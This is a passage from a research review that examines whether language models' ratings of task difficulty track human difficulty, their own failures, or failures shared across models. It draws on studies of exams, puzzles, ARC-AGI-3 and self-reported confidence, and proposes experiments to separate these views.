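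This comparison puts the ratings at a disadvantage because the figure for failures pools 21 models, which removes much of the random error, while the figure for ratings averages the results of individual models. Li and colleagues also pooled the ratings of the models that agreed best with the students. On SAT mathematics, these pooled ratings reached a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.386 for the pooled failures. Selecting the models this way inflates the 0.66 somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the whole gap. On the medical questions, pooling did not help because few models rated them well, although GPT-5's ratings alone reached 0.36, compared with 0.134 for the pooled failures. The claim therefore holds for good raters and for pooled ratings, but not for the typical model.

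This matters for the view that ratings describe what is hard for models in general. If a model's ratings reflected only shared model difficulty, their correlation with student difficulty would be their correlation with shared model difficulty multiplied by the correlation between shared model difficulty and student difficulty. A product of two correlations cannot be larger than either of them, so the ratings could not correlate with student difficulty more strongly than the models' failures do.

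GPT-4.1's ratings exceed this limit on all four exams, with correlations of 0.30, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.48 against limits of 0.134, 0.309, 0.304 and 0.386. Across all 21 models and four exams, the ratings exceed the limit in 46 of 84 cases. In those cases, the ratings seem to contain information about students that is missing from the models' record of failures, as one would expect if models learn about difficulty from human text.

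The ceiling effect weakens this argument because it probably lowers the measured correlation between shared model difficulty and student difficulty, especially on the medical exam. On the Cambridge exam, where over 90% of the models solved only about a third of the questions, the measured limit should be closer to the true one, and GPT-4.1 exceeds it by 0.18.

### What an AUROC of 0.56 can show

Li and colleagues describe the low AUROC values as "metacognitive blindness" and conclude that models lack introspection. Their prompt is a poor test of introspection because it asked the model to act as someone writing tests for students and supplied the correct answer. A model that followed this prompt perfectly would report student difficulty, and its ratings would predict its own failures only to the extent that it fails on the same questions as students. A low AUROC could therefore mean that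 the model followed the prompt.

A rough calculation shows what AUROC to expect from a rating that contains only information about student difficulty. Write r for the correlation between the ratings and student difficulty. If the two rankings have a straight-line relation, then

AUROC(ratings) − 0.5 = r × (AUROC(students) − 0.5),

where AUROC(students) measures how well student difficulty itself predicts the model's failures. Li and colleagues do not report this last quantity, but one can calculate how high it would need to be.

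For the average model, r is 0.28 and the ratings have an AUROC of 0.56. Student difficulty would need an AUROC of about 0.71 to account for this by itself, or about 0.68 for GPT-4.1. Both figures are plausible. The typical result in this study is therefore close to what purely human-referenced ratings would produce, and is weak evidence about whether the model could have predicted its own failures if asked to.

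GPT-5's ratings, by contrast, predicted its own errors best of all 21 models, although nine other models' ratings matched student difficulty more closely. With an r of 0.34 and an AUROC of 0.67, student difficulty would have to predict GPT-5's failures perfectly under the formula. If the rankings follow a normal curve instead of a straight line, the required AUROC drops to about 0.88, which would still mean that GPT-5 fails almost only where students do.

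The Cambridge questions show this most clearly. GPT-5 failed about 33 of the 793, and its difficulty ratings predicted those failures with an AUROC of 0.73. Student difficulty could explain that figure only if GPT-5 had failed exactly the 33 questions students found hardest. If student difficulty predicted GPT-5's failures with a more ordinary AUROC of 0.75, the ratings should have reached only about 0.59.

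So GPT-5's ratings probably contain some information about its failures beyond what people find hard. Li and colleagues treat 0.67 as poor, and it is poor for anyone who wants to rely on the ratings, but ratings that predict failures poorly can still partly reflect the model's own failures.

These results are uncertain because they rest on few failures. With 33 failures, sampling error alone could move the AUROC by about 0.10 in either direction. GPT-5 failed only about 36 medical questions and 32 SAT reading questions, and its AUROC of 0.60 on the medical exam is only just distinguishable from guessing. Stronger models would fail even fewer questions on these exams.

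The extra information may also not be specific to GPT-5. A question that is ambiguous or has a mistaken answer key could lead every model to rate it as hard and be marked wrong on it, even if it isn't especially hard for students. Holding student difficulty fixed would not remove this effect, because it comes from difficulty that the models share.

Showing the correct answer could raise or lower the AUROC. Suppose GPT-5 would have chosen option B, and the prompt states that the answer is C. The mismatch might lead GPT-5 to treat the question as tricky, which would raise the AUROC even if it could not have anticipated the mistake from the question alone. Or GPT-5 might find a justification for C and judge the question easy, which would lower the AUROC.

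A coarse rating scale also lowers the AUROC. On the SAT exams, the models had only three labels, and AUROC counts a tie between a failed and a solved question as half a success. If 70% of such pairs tie and the failed question has the harder label in 80% of the rest, the AUROC is 0.35 + 0.24 = 0.59, even though the model is right about 80% of the pairs it distinguishes. Li and colleagues' ratings were tightly clustered, so ties may hide some of the information in them.

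### Telling a model to be a weak student

If a model could imitate weaker students, researchers could learn from its wrong answers what people find hard, without testing real students. Li and colleagues tried this by telling each model to act as a weak, average or strong student. The medical prompt for the weak student, for example, included the sentence "You are a weak student with low-level medical proficiency."

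The models were hardly less accurate when they answered as weak students. GPT-5's accuracy on SAT mathematics fell from 92.4% to 91.4%, and 12 of the 21 models answered slightly more medical exam questions correctly in that role than without one. The largest fall was 5.5 percentage points, for Llama2-13B on the medical exam. Li and colleagues call this a "curse of knowledge", meaning that a model that can answer a question correctly does not reproduce the mistakes of someone who can't.

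The roles also affected the difficulty ratings inconsistently. Any one role might improve or reduce a model's agreement with the students, but averaging the ratings from all the prompts raised the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.35. GPT-5's correlation rose the most, from 0.34 to 0.47.

Li and colleagues plausibly attribute this gain to averaging out random errors rather than to successful imitation. On the SAT, averaging also breaks ties by turning three labels into a finer scale. Averaging several ratings from the ordinary prompt would show how much of the gain comes from the roles themselves.

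Telling a model to act like a weak student barely changes which problems it can solve, so its own attempts would give it almost the same signal about difficulty in every role. Any information it has about students' mistakes must come mainly from a source other than those attempts.

### Ratings on problems without a ceiling

The strongest models failed too few of Li and colleagues' questions to give precise results. Piyush Akimitsu avoided this problem in *Wrong and More Confident* by using 60 graduate microeconomics problems that do not appear in public benchmarks in their current form. He had 38 models answer each version of every problem five times. On the ordinary versions, the best model got 83.4% right and the worst 27.4%. Success rates on individual problems ranged from 0.3% to 98.7%.

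In a separate conversation, each model was told to rate the difficulty of every problem from 1 to 10 without solving it first. The ratings covered most of the scale and averaged 5.88. The table divides the model-problem pairs into four groups by rating.

| Model's rating | Accuracy | Combinations in which the model never succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 12.8% |
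| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 42.3% |

The correlation between rating and accuracy was weak, at −0.185. Good difficulty ratings would have a strongly negative correlation, because accuracy should fall as ratings rise. Almost all of the correlation came from the upper half of the scale. A problem that a model rated 3 was no more likely to be solved than one it rated 6.

Treating the four groups as ratings gives an AUROC of about 0.60, slightly above the average for Li and colleagues' exams. Even the best model missed one ordinary problem in six, so a ceiling effect cannot explain this weak result.

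However, differences in how models use the scale may hide part of the connection. If one model rates most problems 7 and another rates most of them 4, pooling their ratings adds variation unrelated to either model's record. A correlation calculated separately for each model could be stronger than −0.185.

Across the 38 models, a model's average difficulty rating had almost no correlation with its overall accuracy (Spearman −0.07). If the ratings described each model's own chances of failure on a common scale, the model that solved 83% of the problems should have rated them as much easier than the one that solved 27%. The near-zero correlation is what we would expect if the ratings describe how hard the problems are for people, or for models in general. But models could also rank the problems by their own chances of failure and use the scale differently, so that a 5 from one model means something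 different from a 5 from another. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a common scale than against the idea that models rate difficulty by their own failures.

### An irrelevant passage

Akimitsu also made a second version of each problem by adding a passage that looked relevant but wasn't needed. The correct answer and the method for finding it stayed the same. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

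The models nevertheless rated the longer versions 0.18 points easier on the ten-point scale. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071), so the safer conclusion is that the ratings did not rise. If the models were rating difficulty by their own failures, the ratings should have risen, because the passage made each problem harder for them.

This is better evidence than a correlation across different problems, because hard problems differ from easy ones in topic, length and many other ways, while the two versions here contain the same economics. The passage changed how difficult the task was for the models, but their ratings did not change to match.

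The result does not show that the ratings follow human difficulty instead. Nobody tested either version on people, and an irrelevant passage might mislead students too. If it did, a rating that tracked students' actual failures should also have risen. A rating based on the apparent type of problem, such as a standard monopoly problem, would stay about the same whether or not the passage misled students.

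The models also had to rate the problems without attempting them, which limits what one can infer from their failure to detect the trap. A model might go wrong only when it reaches the step where the passage suggests a false assumption, so what it had computed by the end of the question may not have contained any sign of the error. Accuracy fell most on the problems that the models rated as easiest, by 17.6 percentage points, compared with 6.1 on those they rated as hardest. Part of this difference arises because accuracy cannot fall on problems that a model never solves.

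Because the study has no human solve rates, nobody can calculate whether the correlation of −0.185 would remain if human difficulty were held fixed. The data do allow a different test that needs no human results. A problem's human difficulty and shared model difficulty are the same whichever model rates it. If the models that rated a problem as unusually hard, relative to their own average, also failed it more often than their overall ability would predict, their ratings would contain information specific to them. Akimitsu's data, with 38 models and 60 problems, would suit this comparison well.

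### Fractions that look easy

Ratings can also miss what people find hard, even when they rank tasks reasonably well. In *The “Easy Trap”*, La Hadi, Alibasa and colleagues (2026) gave 32 multiple-choice arithmetic questions to 770 second-year undergraduates at an Indonesian university. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.2 and Microsoft Copilot each rated every question five times on a scale from 1 to 100.

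The ratings ranked the questions far better than those in Li and colleagues' study. They correlated with the students' IRT difficulty values at between 0.52 (Copilot) and 0.70 (Claude), and with the share of students who failed each question at between 0.60 and 0.78. With only 32 questions, a true correlation between about 0.46 and 0.85 could produce Claude's 0.70, so the order of the four systems means little. The mix of topics may also have raised the correlations, because a rater that knew only that schools teach fractions after whole numbers would get part of the ranking right.

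The largest errors were on fractions. The table shows the five questions whose difficulty the systems underestimated most.

| Question | Students correct | Average rating (1–100) | Common wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ÷ 1/2 | 34.2% | 12.3 | 50, 100 |
| Estimate 12/13 + 7/8 | 38.4% | 13.1 | 19, 21 |
| 2 3/5 + 1 2/3 | 42.6% | 17.1 | 3 5/8, 3 8/15 |
| 2/3 − 3/5 | 44.9% | 14.5 | 1/2, 1/5 |
| 12/15 ÷ 4/15 | 55.3% | 13.3 | 3/15, 1/5 |

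The wrong answers follow familiar misunderstandings. Students who think division always makes a number smaller calculate 100 ÷ 1/2 as 50. When estimating 12/13 + 7/8, some students add the numerators to get 19 or the denominators to get 21. Each fraction is close to 1, so the sum is close to 2.

La Hadi and colleagues argue that the systems rate questions by their place in the school curriculum. Fractions come early, so the systems rate a short calculation with fractions as easy, even though many adults still get it wrong. This fits the view that models repeat human ideas of what is hard, but the ratings appear to reflect what teachers and textbooks expect of students rather than how often students fail.

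However, the low ratings also fit the systems' own abilities. La Hadi and colleagues did not report how the four systems did on the questions, but systems of this kind can almost certainly divide 100 by a half. A rating of 12 out of 100 would then accurately describe how hard the task is for the system. An easy rating for a question that traps people therefore has at least two explanations, as with the AIME problem in which people count one pair twice.

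The order of the ratings is better evidence of whose errors they reflect than their level is. If a system solves all 32 questions, it has no failures that could explain why it rates some as harder than others. The rankings still matched the students' results quite well, so they must come mostly from human ideas of difficulty or from features that make a question harder for people, such as the number of steps. The low ratings on fractions could still be partly due to how easily the system solves them.

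If the ratings describe what should be hard for a typical adult, part of the mismatch could also arise because these undergraduates were weaker at fractions than that. But a difference in general ability would make every question harder, so it would not explain why the same systems' ratings were in line with the students' results on the other topics but not on fractions.

Gemini also changed its rating between runs on 10 of the 11 fraction questions, which La Hadi and colleagues take as a sign that misconceptions make it less certain. Many of these changes were small. For 100 ÷ 1/2, its ratings varied between 10 and 15. These were consistently far too low, so averaging more runs would not have corrected them.

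### Which quantities each study measured

These studies reach different conclusions partly because they measured different things. Three other studies ask for difficulty ratings in different ways. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) has 12 models rate questions from 0 to 100 for difficulty relative to the examinees. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) has each model rank four questions by how hard it expects to find them, and defines difficulty by both correctness and the number of tokens used. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 rates the same tasks once for a typical language model and once for a typical college graduate. These ratings serve as a baseline in a study of how well other models predict their own performance.

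| Study | Whose difficulty the model rates | Results or judgements compared with the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Students', with the correct answer shown | Students' results, the model's own results and the results of all 21 models |
| *Wrong and More Confident* | The problem's, without solving it | The model's own results |
| La Hadi and colleagues | The arithmetic question's, from 1 to 100 | Students' results |
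| *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* | Examinees' | Examinees' results |
| *The Self-Execution Benchmark* | The model's own | The model's own results and token use |
| *Beyond Confidence* | A typical language model's and, separately, a college graduate's | Other models' results |
| *QuantumBench* | The quantum physics question's | Human experts' labels |

A study that properly separated the views would need the first row's comparisons with a different prompt. Researchers would ask the model either how hard the task is, without saying for whom, or how hard the model itself would find it, and they would not reveal the task's answer. With results from people and from the same model, they could hold each kind of difficulty fixed in turn. Results from other models would show whether any remaining link with the model's failures is specific to that model.

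Li and colleagues' exams could supply most of the data needed. The students' results and the 21 models' answers already exist, so only the ratings would have to be collected again. Researchers could even use the existing ratings to test whether GPT-5's ratings are still linked to its own failures when student difficulty and the other models' failures are held fixed. For GPT-5, SAT mathematics would be the best exam to start with, because the model failed about 105 questions on it, three times as many as on any other exam.

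## Tasks where human and model difficulty come apart

When people and models fail on nearly the same tasks, all three views predict much the same ratings, and controlling for human difficulty works poorly. If difficulty for people and difficulty for the model have a correlation of r, separating their effects on the model's ratings takes 1 / (1 − r²) times as many tasks as it would if they were uncorrelated. That is about 1.3 times as many at a correlation of 0.5, and more than five times as many at 0.9.

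Tasks on which people and models differ sharply give a more direct test. If people solve a puzzle in half a minute and a model nearly always fails it, a difficulty rating of 2 out of 10 matches human performance and a 9 matches the model's. A good test also needs tasks that are easy for both and tasks that are hard for both. Without them, a model that weighted human and model difficulty equally would give every task the same rating, and its ratings would seem to follow neither.

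### Easy for people, hard for models

The clearest gap between human and model difficulty comes from ActiveVision, a set of 85 picture puzzles. Zhang, Tao and colleagues built it for *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) to test whether models keep looking back at an image as they reason. In one type of puzzle, the solver counts the closed loops in a tangle, and in another, the solver lists the labeled points along a winding curve in order. A program draws each puzzle from random shapes and curves, which determines the right answer, and an image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic picture.

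Three people made ten errors in 255 answers, an average score of 96.1%, and took about 34 seconds per puzzle. The sample is small, but the puzzles are clearly easy for people like them. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 10.6% at its highest reasoning setting and none in 11 of the 17 puzzle types. The models date from July 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

ActiveVision distinguishes what is hard for humans from what is hard for models, but it barely distinguishes between models. The six models gave a total of 30 correct answers, so there were at least 55 of the 85 puzzles that none of them solved. If GPT-5.5 rated these puzzles as hard, the rating would match its own results and those of models in general equally well.

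Correlations within the set would not help much to show which standard a model uses, because people solve nearly all of the tasks and models solve almost none. The useful measure is how difficult the model rates these tasks compared with other tasks.

Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, solved 3.5% of the same puzzles unaided and 50.6% when it could write and run programs to analyse the picture. The puzzles are equally hard for people in both cases. If the model rates difficulty by its own failures, its ratings should therefore drop when it has the tools, but if it rates by human standards, they should stay the same.

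The evidence from office work is weaker. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across emails and bank records. Of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. One cause is that agents work from occasional screenshots, so they may click where a moving pop-up used to be, while a person would close it without thinking.

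Human difficulty here means completion time, as estimated by two annotators, and many people can still get a quick task wrong. The threshold for agents was also high. A task counted as easy if five models averaged more than 0.7 of the available credit, while the best configuration in the study averaged about 0.55 over all tasks. The 11.1% may also represent a single task. If the comparison covers all 108 tasks, the rounded percentages are only possible with nine quick tasks, one of which was easy for agents.

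Tasks that take people longer were also more often hard for agents. This share was 44.4% for quick tasks, 57.4% for tasks that take people up to two hours, and 76.3% for longer ones. Agents did much worse than people overall, but a rating based on human completion time would still put the tasks in roughly the right order of difficulty for agents.

The difficulty ranking of word puzzles differs between people and models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) tested 39 model configurations, each a combination of a model and its settings, on 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. In these puzzles, players list words that use only seven given letters and must include one specified letter. The study also had success rates from 10,000 human solvers for each puzzle.

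| Word | People who found it | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| data | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| papa | 88.8% | 95.7% |
| annotation | 86.1% | 96.6% |
| loll | 83.4% | 98.3% |

Tuck and Verma suggest that models pass over words with unusual letter patterns, though they did not test this explanation.

Thirty of the 39 configurations are versions of Qwen3, and even the best of these found less than a quarter of the words. But the other nine, versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, also missed words. "Data" appeared in five puzzles, so the 39 configurations had 195 chances to find it, and they found it about 12 times. Even if the nine accounted for all 12, they missed the word in 73% of their chances. By the same calculation, they missed "loll" in at least 93% of their chances.

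Tuck and Verma picked these words out of 2,007 as extreme cases. Across all the words, human difficulty correlated positively with a model's misses, at 0.28 to 0.42. Human solvers could also use hints, such as a grid showing how many words remained for each first letter and length, but the models had no hints.

The puzzles are also awkward for testing difficulty ratings, because asking a model how hard it is to find "data" gives away the answer. The model would have to rate whole puzzles, which average out much of the difference between individual words.

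### Hard for people, easy for one model

The best models can solve some puzzles that most people get wrong, as van Noord and Voors found in *The Shared Word* (2026). Each of their 200 test puzzles gives clues to three meanings of one Dutch word. For example, the clues for "advocaat" might describe a football coach, a drink like eggnog and a legal profession. Each puzzle had three human answers, and 54.0% of all the human answers were right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, got 88.8% right. On the 43 puzzles where all three human answers were wrong, it got 72.5% right.

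Of the 27 combinations of model and setting in the study, only Sol and the related model Luna, both at their highest reasoning setting, solved more than half of those 43. If Sol rated them "easy", the rating would fit its own results but not those of people or of models in general. On the exam questions that students find hard, by contrast, an "easy" rating would also fit the results of nearly all models.

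Three answers are too few to show that a puzzle is hard for people. At these participants' accuracy, about 19 of the 200 puzzles would have received three wrong answers by chance even if all were equally hard, so some of the 43 are probably no harder than average.

Sol also failed more often on the puzzles that people missed. It failed 27.5% of its attempts on the 43 puzzles that all three people missed, and 4.7% on the 57 that all three solved. Ranking the puzzles only by how many of the three people missed them would predict Sol's failures with an AUROC of about 0.71. Ratings based purely on human difficulty could do about as well, but they would be too high for Sol's own failure rate, because Sol would rate as very hard many puzzles that it usually solves.

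Even on simple tasks, one model can perform very differently from the rest. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to make experimental participants exert effort. The models averaged 100% on adding three numbers, 27.2% on counting the zeros in a 15 × 10 table, and 25.0% on small sudokus, but GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the sudokus. If GPT-5.2 rated these sudokus as hard, its rating would match the performance of other models, or perhaps people, but not its own. The researchers did not measure human solve rates. They also limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning, which may explain some of the failures.

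### What each view predicts a model would say

The table applies the three views to tasks from these studies. The human column for the sudokus and sums is a guess.

| Task and model | If ratings follow human difficulty | If they follow the model's own difficulty | If they follow shared model difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveVision puzzle, GPT-5.5 without tools | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Dutch puzzle that all three people missed, GPT-5.6 Sol | Hard | Fairly easy | Hard |
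| Small sudoku, GPT-5.2 | Probably moderate | Easy | Hard |
| Sum of three numbers, any of the 23 models | Probably easy | Easy | Easy |

A model's difficulty ratings for the picture puzzles and the Dutch puzzles could distinguish all three views. A model with GPT-5.5's record on the pictures and Sol's record on the Dutch puzzles would rate the pictures as easier if it followed human difficulty, the Dutch puzzles as easier if it followed its own difficulty, and both as hard if it followed shared model difficulty. No model appears in both studies, so this test would first require running one model on both sets.

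None of these benchmark papers reports models' own ratings of difficulty or predictions of success. Tuck and Verma use the word "calibration" to mean the correlation between human difficulty and models' misses. The predictions in the table therefore still need testing.

One simple test would show a model a picture puzzle and a Dutch puzzle and ask which is harder. Asking for a choice instead of a numeric rating avoids the problem that models may use the same scale differently. The researcher should choose the puzzles using one batch of attempts, then measure the model's failure rate on new attempts at the same puzzles. Otherwise, some puzzles will be in the test only because the model had an unlucky run on them.

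If GPT-5.5 called the picture puzzles hard, that would count against the view that it only repeats human standards, though people write so little about tracing a rope with their eyes that a model might have no clear human standard to repeat. An "easy" rating would be harder to interpret, because the model may not detect its own failures. On puzzles that ask which parts of two panels differ, GPT-5.5 at its three highest reasoning settings answered "none" nearly every time and missed every real difference, so it may have had no sign that the puzzles were difficult. Zhang and colleagues found that agents that wrote their own image-analysis programs similarly accepted wrong results, even when the pictures they had just produced showed the error.

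A model might also rate the Dutch puzzles as "easy" because it is overconfident and rates everything as easy. Having it rate tasks that both people and the model usually fail would reveal this.

### A gap that closed within six months

How hard a task is for models can change much faster than how hard it is for humans. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from March 2026, consists of games on a grid of colored cells. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans can solve 100% of the games, while the best AI model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

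Neither figure is an ordinary solve rate. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them completed every level. So up to eight of the ten may have failed a game that counts as solvable, though six or more completed many of the games.

The AI score measures how few moves a model needs, as well as whether it finishes. For each completed level, the score is

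min(1.15, h / a)²,

where a is the number of moves the model made and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many moves as people gets 25% for that level, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that completed only the introductory one, at the human pace, would score 6.7%. So 0.50% means that the early models got almost nowhere, but not that they solved one game in 200.

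In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used the Standard harness, the software ARC Prize uses to run every model under the same minimal conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the same harness.

Astra reached 99.9% with a harness that also uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations. In one run with this harness, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Under these conditions, people no longer had the huge advantage they had on these games in March.

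How difficult a game is for a model depends heavily on the harness, which makes it harder to say what an accurate rating of the model's own difficulty would be. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when the harness kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on the harness and the amount of reasoning. A model that rates a game before playing it may not know which harness it will have.

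A model that based its ratings on articles from spring 2026, when AI scored below 1%, would rate these games as extremely hard for AI even if it could complete most of them. A rating based on human difficulty would not become outdated this way, because the games are as hard for people as they were in March.

Researchers could turn this into a test by asking Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to rate the same games. Human difficulty would then be the same for all three models, so researchers would not need to control for it statistically. If the ratings follow human difficulty, they should stay about the same from one model to the next. If they follow how hard each model finds the games, they should fall steeply. Because models use rating scales differently, each should also rate some tasks on which all three perform equally well, as a baseline for the game ratings.

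Newer articles reporting that AI can now play the games could still explain a fall in the ratings. Astra would be especially useful for ruling this out if its training data ended before reports of high scores appeared. That data would still describe the games as nearly impossible for AI, so a low difficulty rating would have to come from another source.

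## Whether rewording the question or giving feedback makes ratings self-referential

A model asked "How hard is this?" isn't told whose difficulty to rate, so it may ignore its own failures because of the wording rather than because it lacks information. Researchers can test this by asking how hard the task is for the model itself, or by telling the model how it did on earlier tasks, and checking whether its ratings change.

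### What each wording could elicit

| What the question is about | Example | What the answer could draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, for nobody in particular | How hard is this, from 1 to 10? | Human labels, the model's own chances, or what AI tends to get wrong |
| Difficulty for students | How hard will students find this? | What the model has learned about people |
| Difficulty for the model | How hard is this for you? | Its own chances, or a general picture of AI systems |
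| Probability of success | How likely are you to solve this? | The same, on a scale that results can check |
| Effort | How much effort does this take? | The number of steps, or the length of the model's own working |
| Ability | How able are you to do this? | A belief about its skill in the subject |
| A comparison | Which of these two is harder? | Any of the above |

A model should solve about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. A difficulty rating of 7 out of 10 implies no particular success rate, so researchers can check only whether the ratings are in the right order. The effort a task takes can also differ from the risk of failing it. A long multiplication may take many steps that a model always gets right, while a question about a date it never learned takes no effort to answer, but the answer is wrong.

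Asking a model which question is harder can also leave unclear who it should be harder for. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* avoids this ambiguity by asking models which question would be harder for the examinees. Researchers themselves use "difficulty" in different ways. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines a problem's measured difficulty as the share of a chosen set of language models that fail it, which other researchers might call shared model difficulty.

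When the prompt doesn't say for whom a problem is difficult, models' ratings seem to largely follow human standards. Ballon and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compare pairs of algebra problems from Omni-MATH with the instruction "Assess which problem is more difficult. Do not solve them." The resulting scores for 1,876 problems correlated at 0.80 or higher with the human difficulty labels, and the two models' scores agreed closely. In a separate test on 100 problems, half from the easiest tier and half from the hardest, the problems a model got wrong were not necessarily those it judged hardest.

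The labels are not fully independent of the models. Some come from ratings on Art of Problem Solving, which the models may have seen in training. GPT-4o labeled the contests that had no such rating, using the rated ones as examples. Part of the 0.80 therefore reflects agreement between language models that learned the same scale. o3 failed about 310 of the problems, which is enough to test whether its choices follow its own failures after controlling for the labels and Gemini's failures, but Ballon and colleagues do not report that analysis.

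### Changing only the person or system in the question

The cleanest test of wording keeps the task the same and changes only whom the question is about. Blandfort and Pawar did this by asking models about themselves and about AI in general, and found almost no difference once the models could see the exact questions. The 95% interval for the change in correlation from asking a model about itself runs from −0.10 to 0.03, so using the word "you" is unlikely to help much, at least for predictions about groups of questions.

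They also checked whether a model's self-reports help predict its own results once other models' results are taken into account. When models had only a description of the situation, the partial correlation between self-reports and results was 0.04, which could easily be chance. It was 0.12 when models saw the exact questions (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). This small gain came mainly from the tests of demographic bias and of giving in to users. On the accuracy test, other models' results left little to explain.

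Asking models which school or university subject they would do better in, instead of asking them to estimate their accuracy directly, improved their predictions when they saw only a description of the subjects but worsened them when they saw the exact questions. With descriptions, the correlation with actual accuracy was 0.29 for comparisons and 0.06 for direct estimates. With the exact questions, it was 0.09 for comparisons and 0.43 for direct estimates.

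Two other studies from 2026 vary whom the question is about, but neither tests whether difficulty ratings are self-referential. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in the same answer when it appears in the model's own message and in the user's. This shows how a model judges an existing answer, not how hard it expects a task to be. In *Beyond Confidence*, only an outside model rates difficulty for language models and for college graduates.

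None of these studies had one model rate the same task's difficulty for students, for itself and without specifying anyone. Such a study would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could subtract each task's student rating from its "for you" rating, which would cancel anything the two share, such as a bias toward high numbers. If the model could distinguish the two questions and had information about itself, the difference should be largest on tasks that it fails and students solve, such as the picture puzzles in ActiveVision. If the two ratings were nearly identical on those tasks, rewording the question would have done little to make the ratings self-referential.

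Differences between ratings are noisy, however. If repeated ratings with the same wording correlate at 0.9 and ratings with the two wordings correlate at 0.8, the usual formula gives the difference a reliability of

(0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5,

so half of its variation would be noise. Researchers would need to average several ratings per wording.

### Asking for the probability of success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their own probability of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model attempted the tasks in separate conversations. The researchers set the reasoning budget to zero for models that can reason at length before answering, since these models could otherwise solve a task before giving their estimate.

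Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most still tended to give higher probabilities to the tasks they solved than to those they failed (AUROC above 0.5). Newer and more capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to distinguish solved from failed tasks better. Barkan and colleagues found no such trend within the Llama or GPT families, though most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

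A model's overconfidence does not show whether its estimates follow difficulty for the model or for humans, because adding 20 percentage points to every estimate would leave their order unchanged. The better-than-chance AUROC does not show this either, since estimates based on human difficulty could also produce it. Barkan and colleagues had no human results on these tasks, so they could not hold human difficulty fixed. They did have several models' results on the same tasks, which could be used to compare how well each model's estimates predict its own failures and those of the other models.

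### Effort, ability and self-rated skill

*Beyond Confidence*, by Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, tested rating questions that do not mention success. Twelve models attempted questions from 38 tasks in eight domains, including mathematics, coding and understanding people. After each answer, the model rated its effort, understanding and ability from 1 to 10, along with its confidence and three qualities related to emotion, such as how pleasant the task was.

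Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On the standard tasks, using each model's most predictive rating instead of confidence raised the AUROC by an average of 10.1 percentage points for proprietary models and 8.4 points for open ones. On the hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. Choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results inflates these figures a little, but effort came out ahead too often for this to explain most of the gains.

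Confidence also did better when the prompt asked for it more carefully. On a subset of the tasks, the GPT model's ability ratings had an AUROC of 0.89. Its confidence ratings reached 0.88 when the model rated each step of its working, and 0.89 when it rated four possible answers. For the Qwen and Llama models in this comparison, effort still did much better than confidence.

A rating can reach a high AUROC in a mixed set of tasks without any information about individual questions. Suppose half the questions are of a kind the model solves 90% of the time, and half are of a kind it solves 30% of the time. If it rates every question of the harder kind 8 and every one of the easier kind 3, the AUROC is about 0.81, counting ties as half. Effort also did best most often within single domains, but each domain still contained two to five tasks.

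Bhattacharyya and colleagues report two results that suggest effort ratings reflect more than the type of task. The effort and ability ratings kept most of their power to predict failure after the researchers controlled for an outside model's difficulty ratings. Larger models also reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, as one would expect if the ratings partly followed the model's own difficulty. By contrast, the average difficulty ratings of Akimitsu's 38 models had almost no connection with how well the models did.

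However, the outside ratings are judgements, which remove less of the effect of human difficulty than measured solve rates would. The models also rated their effort after answering, so their ratings could reflect how long the working was and whether the answer looked doubtful, which an observer could also judge from the same answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat the ratings as signals that may help predict failure, and do not claim that they come from introspection.

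Questions about effort were most predictive on reasoning tasks, while questions about confidence and ability did better on recall tasks. This makes sense because recalling a wrong fact need not take more effort than recalling a right one.

In a separate experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked six models to reflect before attempting the hard questions. The models could decline to answer. The table shows the percentage of answered questions that each model got right.

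| Model | Had to answer | Could decline | Considered confidence first | Considered effort first | Considered confidence, effort and ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
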